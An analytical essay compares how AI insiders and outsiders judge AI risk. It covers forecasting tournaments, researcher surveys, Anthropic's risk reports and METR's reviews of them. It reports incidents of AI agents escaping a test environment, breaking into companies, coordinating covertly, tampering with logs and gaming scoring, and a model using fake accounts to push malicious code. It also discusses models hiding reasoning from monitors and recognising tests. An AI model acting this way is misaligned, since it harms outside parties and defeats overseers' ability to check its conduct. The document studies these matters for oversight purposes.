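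The two sides also tended to differ on whether "not soon" meant "not dangerous". In a 2016 article, Etzioni reported that 67.5 per cent of the AI researchers he had surveyed expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the survey had not asked about a threat. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" himself and was still worried. Etzioni replied, reasonably, that scientists should base statements about risk on data, but his own data covered only timing. He also apologised for quoting a colleague who had likened the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a prominent voice on AI risk, to Donald Trump.

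### What events have overtaken

In 2016 the panel wrote that every application of AI needed years of specialised research, and two years later Grosz and Stone still called general-purpose AI "science fiction". By late 2026 a single model could write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation, and developers were using such models to help build new ones. These developments remove the main reason the Asilomar panelists gave for doubting an intelligence explosion, though they don't prove that one will happen. The panelists' concern about software that could impersonate people has held up much better.

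The narrower finding of 2016 still stands, since AI has not caused a catastrophe for humankind and 2030 has not arrived. But warnings no longer come mainly from outside the field. In February 2026 Russell said that the heads of the biggest AI companies understood the danger of systems that could overpower people, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (2026).

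## Artificial intelligence, 2022 to 2026: practitioners become more worried than many outsiders

The AI researchers' panels of 2009 and 2016 had mostly tried to calm people outside the field. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, asked AI specialists and skilled outside forecasters how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and the specialists gave a much higher probability.

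### A tournament about extinction

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting world events. The others specialised in a particular danger, such as pandemics or nuclear war, or in extinction risks generally. About 30 were AI specialists, some of whom studied the dangers of AI rather than building it, so not all of them were insiders.

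Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed a partial remedy, also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. The tournament used this method for its long-range questions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

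The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI specialist put it at 3 per cent, about eight times as high. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2 per cent for superforecasters and 12 per cent for specialists. Neither group changed its estimates much over months of argument, although the organisers rewarded persuasive explanations.

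The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but expected one of the best they found to close the 20-point gap by only about one point. Much of their disagreement was about timing. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group saw a 40 per cent chance.

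### Who predicted AI progress better

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters more so than specialists. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that occurred on four AI tests, while specialists had given it 24.6 per cent. One question was when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It did so in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 per cent likely and specialists 8.6 per cent.

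Across all the scored questions, specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended existing trends. On green technology, specialists were further off than superforecasters. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. People who work on a technology may simply tend to expect it to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI.

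Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of later forecasts and found a similar order. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

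Todd co-founded a careers charity that has long urged people to work on AI risk, and chose which forecasts to compare. But the comparison includes forecasts that Todd got wrong, and its results are consistent with the tournament's.

### Why these scores do not settle the risk

The chance of an AI catastrophe this century depends on how likely very capable AI is to arrive and how likely it is to lead to disaster if it does. The scores test only beliefs about its arrival, so someone who scores well could still be badly wrong about the chance of disaster.

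A rough calculation suggests that correcting the superforecasters' view of AI timing need not change their extinction estimate much. In the tournament, the median superforecaster already thought human-level AI about 75 per cent likely by 2100. If that rose to 100 per cent and nothing else changed, the extinction estimate would rise from 0.38 to about 0.5 per cent (0.38/0.75), still a sixth of the specialists' figure. Most of the gap therefore comes from how dangerous the two groups think such AI would be, which no event has yet tested. The institute also found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on the scored questions and their views on long-term risk.

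The pace can still matter indirectly, because fast progress leaves less time to prepare. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among its experts, so many of them are outsiders. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and 10 per cent if it was rapid. A superforecaster who had assumed slow progress and accepted that fivefold difference would have to raise an estimate of 0.38 per cent to 1.9 per cent. But the specialists had also underestimated the pace of progress, so they might have to raise their estimates too.

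### Asking thousands of researchers

A tournament with about 30 AI specialists provides little information about the field as a whole. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, therefore wrote in October 2023 to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues. It received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15 per cent.

A survey of AI researchers asked one group of them for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The researchers' median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put a similar question to an audience at Harvard. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that between 38 and 51 per cent of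 respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

| Who answered | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Forecasting panel's experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100, after slow progress | 2% |
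| Forecasting panel's experts, 2026 | The same, after rapid progress | 10% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 40–60% |

The response rate was only 15 per cent, so frightened researchers may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a good reply to this concern. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. It is therefore unlikely that researchers who were already worried produced the result. This doesn't make 5 per cent a reliable estimate, because many respondents were guessing about something they had barely considered.

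A larger survey, in which a team at University College London questioned over 4,000 AI researchers, gave a different impression. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests they are not. AI Impacts, which organised the rival survey and so is not a neutral judge, objects that only 4 per cent of those invited took part. The results may be compatible, because a researcher who puts the existential risk at 5 per cent may still worry more about misinformation or fraud.

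Opinion has probably shifted since these surveys. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, and Todd took the forecast about mathematics from that survey. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

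Outsiders' views vary at least as much. The Harvard audience was far more alarmed than the researchers, presumably because worried people go to events about extinction. On the forecasting panel, superforecasters gave a 70 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62 per cent from experts and 35 per cent from the public. Yet *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55 to 77 per cent of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Insiders are therefore more worried than superforecasters about extinction, but they are not more worried than all outsiders about every risk.

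### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatories, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by August 2.

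The letter described a "real risk" that AI would soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, because companies were close to automating AI research. No company or country wanted to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow the whole field if necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

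The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the letter is hard to dismiss as the work of a few disaffected employees. Many junior employees also took little risk by signing, because their bosses had signed too. The companies employ many thousands of people, and the letter does not show what employees who didn't sign thought.

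Some insiders went further that September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

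### Three readings of the alarm

**Knowledge.** AI company employees see models months before anyone else and learn of failures that never become public. Company leaders also predicted recent progress better than outsiders did. Some of the alarm followed particular events. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of rapid development, called the July break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and later said that developers might have to pace their work. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers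 intend, and a chief scientist should understand such problems better than a superforecaster.

Academics have also become more worried. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, explains that his colleagues long avoided speculation because earlier generations had promised too much and damaged the field's reputation. Now they can hardly name a concrete task they are sure AI won't do soon. Researchers after 2009 similarly began to worry once their own programs worked. But the risk of catastrophe depends on how governments, armies and ordinary businesses respond as well as on how models behave, and insiders have no special knowledge of those responses.

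Self-selection may explain why practitioners worry more than many outsiders. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely both to want to build it and to fear it. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, and then hired others with similar views. The 2022 tournament may have had a similar bias. About 42 per cent of its specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Under this explanation, employees were worried before they saw anything secret, and then reinforced one another's worries.

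Selection explains the views of company staff better than those of researchers in general, since AI Impacts found the same median among people who had hardly thought about the subject. Selection can also make company staff less worried as a group, because someone who believes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to work on it, or may resign, as Coxon did.

AI companies may benefit from warning about their own products. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Strict rules may suit a large company that can afford lawyers and safety teams, especially if the rules keep smaller competitors out. An agreed slowdown would let the leading companies spend less without losing their lead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the rules that Amodei proposed in November 2026 "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its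 own advantage.

Anthropic's position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives this charge some support. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign an industry letter in favour of such models. Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a rival's answers. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's business and, Anthropic argues, public safety. Anthropic also said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

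Publicity is a poor explanation for warnings from people who give up well-paid jobs to make them. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon denied that the alarm was a marketing stunt and said many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. Employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the July letter, although a rule that burdens one of these companies may help another. Sacks also has a position to defend, since Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown.

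### What would tell them apart

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. Company researchers may expect faster growth because they have seen more, because people who already expect it join companies, or because their shares gain value if it happens. The interviews fit all three explanations.

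A company could test whether employees are alarmed because of what they learn at work or because worried people are more likely to work there, by surveying them when they are hired and again two years later. If selection explains the alarm, new employees should already be as worried as experienced ones. If knowledge explains it, employees should become more worried after they gain access to unreleased models, particularly those who arrived as sceptics.

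The Forecasting Research Institute could run an even better test by giving some superforecasters the confidential evidence that company employees have and comparing their estimates with those of superforecasters who had not seen it. If access made no difference, secret knowledge would be a weak explanation for practitioners' greater worry. The bird flu reviews of 2012 showed how much the choice of speakers and data can matter, so someone other than the companies would need to choose the evidence.

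If money was behind the warnings, they should fade once people leave the industry and sell their shares, although some who leave build new careers on warning about AI. A company is probably sincere if it supports costly rules for itself as well as its rivals, and probably insincere if it praises regulation in public but works against each actual bill. Internal emails released in lawsuits could show whether executives were more frightened in private than in public, as Coxon claims, or less.

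### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have set up larger reviews in which contributors must defend their views to people who disagree, which letters and surveys don't require. The first came out of the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, where governments agreed to commission a shared account of the science. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs it.

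The International AI Safety Report was produced by a mixed group with a strong insider element. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 with 96 contributors, and its second in February 2026 with more than 100. About 30 governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel, while the chair and the organisers assembled a separate team of writers. Many contributors were computer scientists, but the senior advisers to the first edition also included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. AI companies and campaign groups commented on drafts but did not decide the text.

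The International AI Safety Report was meant to summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can reduce them. The second edition concentrated on risks emerging from the most capable AI systems. Neither edition recommended policies, so neither could conclude that new restrictions were unnecessary.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report noted broad agreement that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but described a range of expert opinion about the following years. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition again concluded that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, but warned that they were improving in relevant ways, such as working without supervision. It also noted that models had become better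 at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes tests less reliable.

Bengio, the chair, had warned publicly about human extinction since 2023, but the text was less alarming than his warnings would suggest, probably because it had to report every serious view. That requirement limits the influence of a chair with a settled view, but it also means readers learn that experts disagree without learning how many hold each view or whose reasons are better. The second edition came out five months before the break-in at other companies, so its finding about existing systems may already be out of date.

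### The UN panel and the AI society's own report

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call that attracted more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The members include Bengio, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, and computer scientists from several continents.

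The UN panel's remit is wider than that of Bengio's report. It covers the opportunities and effects of AI as well as the risks, but excludes military uses, so loss of control is one subject among many. The Assembly asked for annual assessments that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The panel's rules keep any one company or country from dominating it, but its work is not fully independent of the earlier review, because Bengio belongs to both groups, which read much the same research.

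The most direct successor to the 2009 panel consisted only of insiders. In March 2025 AAAI, the scientific society that had organised the Asilomar meeting, published a report on the future of AI research. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, chose about two dozen AI researchers to write it. They included Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, and Stuart Russell, who had attacked the 2016 report. The panel was asked to cover 17 topics, from reasoning and hardware to ethics, safety and human-level AI, so it had no reason to issue a single verdict on loss of control.

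This time AAAI surveyed its community and published how the 475 respondents were split, instead of trying to speak for "the overall comfort of scientists". About 76 per cent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce human-level AI. About 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing human-level AI directly. But 70 per cent opposed halting research on human-level AI until people had a way to control it fully.

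These respondents were as much insiders as the company employees who signed the 2026 letter, but they were more doubtful about rapid progress and mostly opposed a halt. The two documents are sixteen eventful months apart, and a person can support tools for a future slowdown and still oppose a halt. Even so, where insiders work seems to affect how they view the danger, and a panel whose insiders all come from universities may reach a calmer conclusion than one whose insiders come from the companies.

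## AI developers' own risk reports and the outsiders who checked them, 2025 to 2026

The AI company employees who asked in July 2026 for ways to slow the field were writing about AI as a whole. Their employers also publish risk reports on particular models. In each report, the developer argues that its model is unlikely to cause severe harm. It describes how the model might contribute to a disaster, gives its evidence that this won't happen, and estimates the remaining danger. The writers work for the company that built the model and hopes to sell it, so a risk report is an insider-only review.

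Outsiders have checked several of these reports since 2025, most often METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. In two other cases, a company and an outsider each investigated the same incident. The company's and outsiders' assessments are unusually closely matched pairs because the outsiders saw at least some of the company's private evidence.

### Anthropic's first report

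Anthropic published its first risk report in October 2025, as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk of sabotage from the models in use that summer at "very low, but not fully negligible". Sabotage here means a misaligned model acting on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model corrupting the training data of future models or distorting decisions inside a major government.

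The conclusion rested on three general claims: Claude Opus 4, the main model covered, was too unreliable to carry out a long, complicated plot, could not hide one, and probably had no lasting wish to attempt one. Anthropic (2025) conceded in the full text that this evidence was less reassuring about harm from a single action, which needs no long plan.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives a verdict on each claim:

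| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 | METR's verdict | A main objection |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes | Agree | Costly set-ups might let it do hour-long software tasks reliably |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mostly agree | It might act on bad goals without ever writing them down |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Mostly agree | It might recognise tests and behave well in them |

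METR agreed that the overall risk was low. It was less impressed by exercises in which auditors had to find a flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The auditors succeeded, but METR thought the flaws were so broad and easy to trigger that finding them was little evidence that auditors could find subtler ones.

The most useful part of the review was METR's question about how Opus 4 had been trained. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies read it for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for writing about misbehaviour, the model may learn to stop writing about it while continuing to misbehave. Anthropic first told METR that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.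 Anthropic's staff knew far more about Opus 4 than METR did, but they hadn't checked this point properly until METR asked.

The two published documents make the original disagreement look smaller than it was. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 problems, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, because Anthropic had fixed many of the others.

METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's risk reports in spring 2026. In March, METR (2026) mainly disputed how well Anthropic's tests would detect misalignment in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating research. Anthropic revised both reports, and METR reviewed the changes.

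### The report of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had in mid-July, chiefly Mythos 5 and one it calls Model 2. The section on misalignment makes eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed.
2. Expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low.
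3. It is very unlikely that the models have severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed and that affects their behaviour everywhere.
4. Expected harm is also low from severe hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe caused by known misalignment or by the kind that appears only in certain situations.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one caused by hidden misalignment that affects everything.
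7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.
8. There is little risk that somebody deliberately built misalignment into a model.

In short, the models probably couldn't cause a catastrophe, probably wouldn't try, and would probably be caught. Anthropic is least confident about the safeguards in claim 6, so its argument relies heavily on claim 3, that the models don't have the misalignment those safeguards would have to stop. It gives four kinds of evidence for claim 3: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a study of how it trained these particular models, and tests of the finished models. On its own, each kind supports at most the conclusion that hidden misalignment is "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by combining all four.

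The four checks offer less protection if they can fail together. If a hidden flaw had a one in five chance of getting past each check, it would get past all four about once in 600 times if the checks were independent, but one time in five if whatever hid it from one check also hid it from the rest. Fouchier's estimate for the bird flu laboratories had the same weakness, since one unnoticed infection could defeat several precautions. The most obvious way for the AI checks to fail together is for a model to recognise that it is being tested, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that this may be more common than it believes.

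Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's answer in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe in July had been low. They believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited (claim 1), and much less because of the company's training and safeguards.

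On claims 2 to 4, about whether the models were misaligned, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. On claims 5 and 6, they had seen examples, left out of the public version by Anthropic, that made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

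Anthropic and METR both reached reassuring conclusions, but for different reasons. The difference matters because METR relied mainly on the models' limited capability, the one reason for comfort that AI companies are working to remove. In 2025 Anthropic could say that its model often failed at tasks longer than tens of minutes. By August 2026 its first claim was only that the models were unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly. If a later model becomes good at that, METR will lose its main reason for thinking the risk low, while Anthropic will still have its other claims.

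Anthropic disclosed some of the evidence against it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, has headings on training that put grading pressure on the models' written reasoning, and on a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. These admissions are good evidence of candour, but they also reflect badly on the safeguards. Anthropic also published a review of the assessment by its model Claude, a questionable choice of reviewer for a report on Claude models.

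### How fast was the research going?

The same report also covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research until people can no longer keep it safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote in public and in private. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97,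 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public sentence was defensible because 1.97 is less than two, but hardly anyone reading it would have guessed that the figure was so close to two. The insiders' private judgment was close to the outsiders', and much of the difference arose when the company decided what to publish. Comparing only the published reports would make insiders seem more complacent than they were.

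METR could not give a precise estimate either. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at a related quantity, how fast the models themselves were improving. Most of the team thought that on well-specified tasks the pace was about twice what it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or three times as fast.

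### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into companies including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI first said the agents had acted on their own to steal the solutions to their cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder. The company later published a fuller report, and it let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's opening statement, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

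According to both accounts, the agents' own conduct was the cause, and no human attacker directed them. The accounts differ more on scale. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Willison (2026) compared METR's report with OpenAI's and considered the number of agents the biggest revelation in METR's.

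The accounts also differ on the agents' motive. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and that some tried to tamper with logs. On this reading, their main aim was to learn how the test was scored, and the answers mattered less.

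Attacking the scoring and the records is worse than stealing answers, which spoils only one test, because it threatens people's ability to find out what a model has done. The investigators' account is less alarming than it might have been in one respect, since the agents still seemed to be aiming only for a good score.

The gap between the accounts doesn't prove that OpenAI played the incident down, since its first explanation came out within days and the investigators had another month. The investigators concentrated on July 7 to July 13, the dates OpenAI had set for the incident. Three people with six days could hardly have read everything that 1,200 agents wrote. Some commentators complained that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

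### Mythos 5 in a British test

For Mythos 5, the outside reviewer reported the problem first. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, challenged the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. On August 4, 2026, AISI reported that the model had gone beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of these runs, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

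Anthropic published its assessment on October 23, alongside a separate one by AISI, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares the two. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested. Improved training would be to Anthropic's credit. If the models had only detected the test, their good behaviour would reveal little about how they behave outside tests, and repeating the same test could not show which explanation was right.

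AISI also had something at stake. It had deliberately connected the test to the internet, as it usually did then but no longer does, so it had a reason to blame the model more than the set-up. Anthropic had a reason to do the opposite, but its basic diagnosis was about as severe as anyone could have asked. It blamed its models as well as poor security in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), written in August about this incident and three others. It said the models had shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

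Anthropic was less thorough at first in looking for other cases. In July it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three in which its models had got into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company noticed them in August while collecting material to show METR, much as it had noticed the training pressure on Opus 4 while preparing for an outsider's visit. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. METR had advised Anthropic in 2025 to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents.

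### How far outside are the outsiders?

METR's staff do not build commercial models and would lose nothing if Anthropic's sales collapsed. Donations fund METR, which has said that it takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free computing credits from them. AISI is part of the British government. By the simplest test, both are outsiders. But evaluators of advanced AI would have no work if nobody built it, much like the toxicologist who studies nanofibres on a nanotechnology grant. They can also do little of that work unless the companies give them access.

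The reviewers and the developers' staff also know one another. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote its October review, used to work at OpenAI. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and answers its title's question with "No." An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and SE Gyges thinks METR could not meet that standard. The essay also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

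These ties could bias an evaluator in either direction. An evaluator has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be invited back, and a reason to be alarmed if its donors and colleagues worry about AI. Many people also join such organisations because they already expect danger. METR accepts that the risk is low but criticises the reasoning, a position that could reflect both pressures or neither.

The terms of each review are easier to compare than anyone's motives:

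| Subject of METR's review | What METR saw | Company's power over METR's text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers to questions, one formal staff interview | Review before publication | Nothing |
| OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | Six days at OpenAI, mostly on one week of activity | Redaction | Nothing important, except where METR noted it |
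| Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Unreleased models' test scores, training metrics, talks with researchers | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR replies that these powers have not changed its conclusions. In 2025 it thought a check before publication was reasonable because the material was sensitive, and it understood that the purpose was to prevent leaks. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic's comments led only to clearer wording and similar small changes. For the November assessment, METR had also won the right to tell readers when a redaction mattered. It has reduced its dependence on any single company by examining several together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its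 *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

The record mostly supports METR. Anthropic did not veto the phrase "far from adequate", as a company that wanted flattery would have, and it kept inviting METR back after two critical reviews in the spring. But outsiders cannot see whether a reviewer softens a draft before the company reads it. METR has also agreed each time that the risk was low, and a company has little reason to suppress a review that agrees with its main conclusion. The arrangement has not yet been tested by a reviewer who disagrees that the risk is low, which is when it would be needed most.

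Secrecy is the more immediate problem. The October review, which METR called "relatively lightweight", was published without redactions, while the assessment with the deepest access had most of its best evidence redacted. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. That is a serious argument when the danger under review is AI research going too fast, but a company guarding its lead would say the same, and only people who have read the redacted passages can judge whether the redactions served safety or protected that lead.

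In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to go further and give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" inside Anthropic, comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Evaluators with that access would see problems that a six-day visit misses, but they would also work alongside the people they assess, as bank supervisors do. Unlike a bank, which cannot remove its supervisors, Anthropic offered this access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

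## What larger samples show: surveys of scientists and studies of medical panels

The reviews described so far number a few dozen at most, and they differ in subject, remit and decade. With so few cases, a modest tendency among insiders to reassure could easily go unnoticed, or a few coincidences could be mistaken for one. Researchers have used larger samples in surveys that asked scientists about the risks of their own field, especially in nanotechnology, and in studies that counted the verdicts of medical panels whose members had something at stake.

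### Developers, toxicologists and the public

The contrast between upstream and downstream scientists is based largely on interviews that Powell published in 2007. *Great deeds or great risks?* (Bertoldo, Mays and colleagues, 2015) reports that most of the engineers, chemists and physicists Powell interviewed thought nanotechnology posed no new or substantial risk, while most of the toxicologists and public health scientists were concerned about its effects on health and the environment. Powell interviewed only 20 people, so the interviews are better evidence of how the two groups reasoned than of how common each view was.

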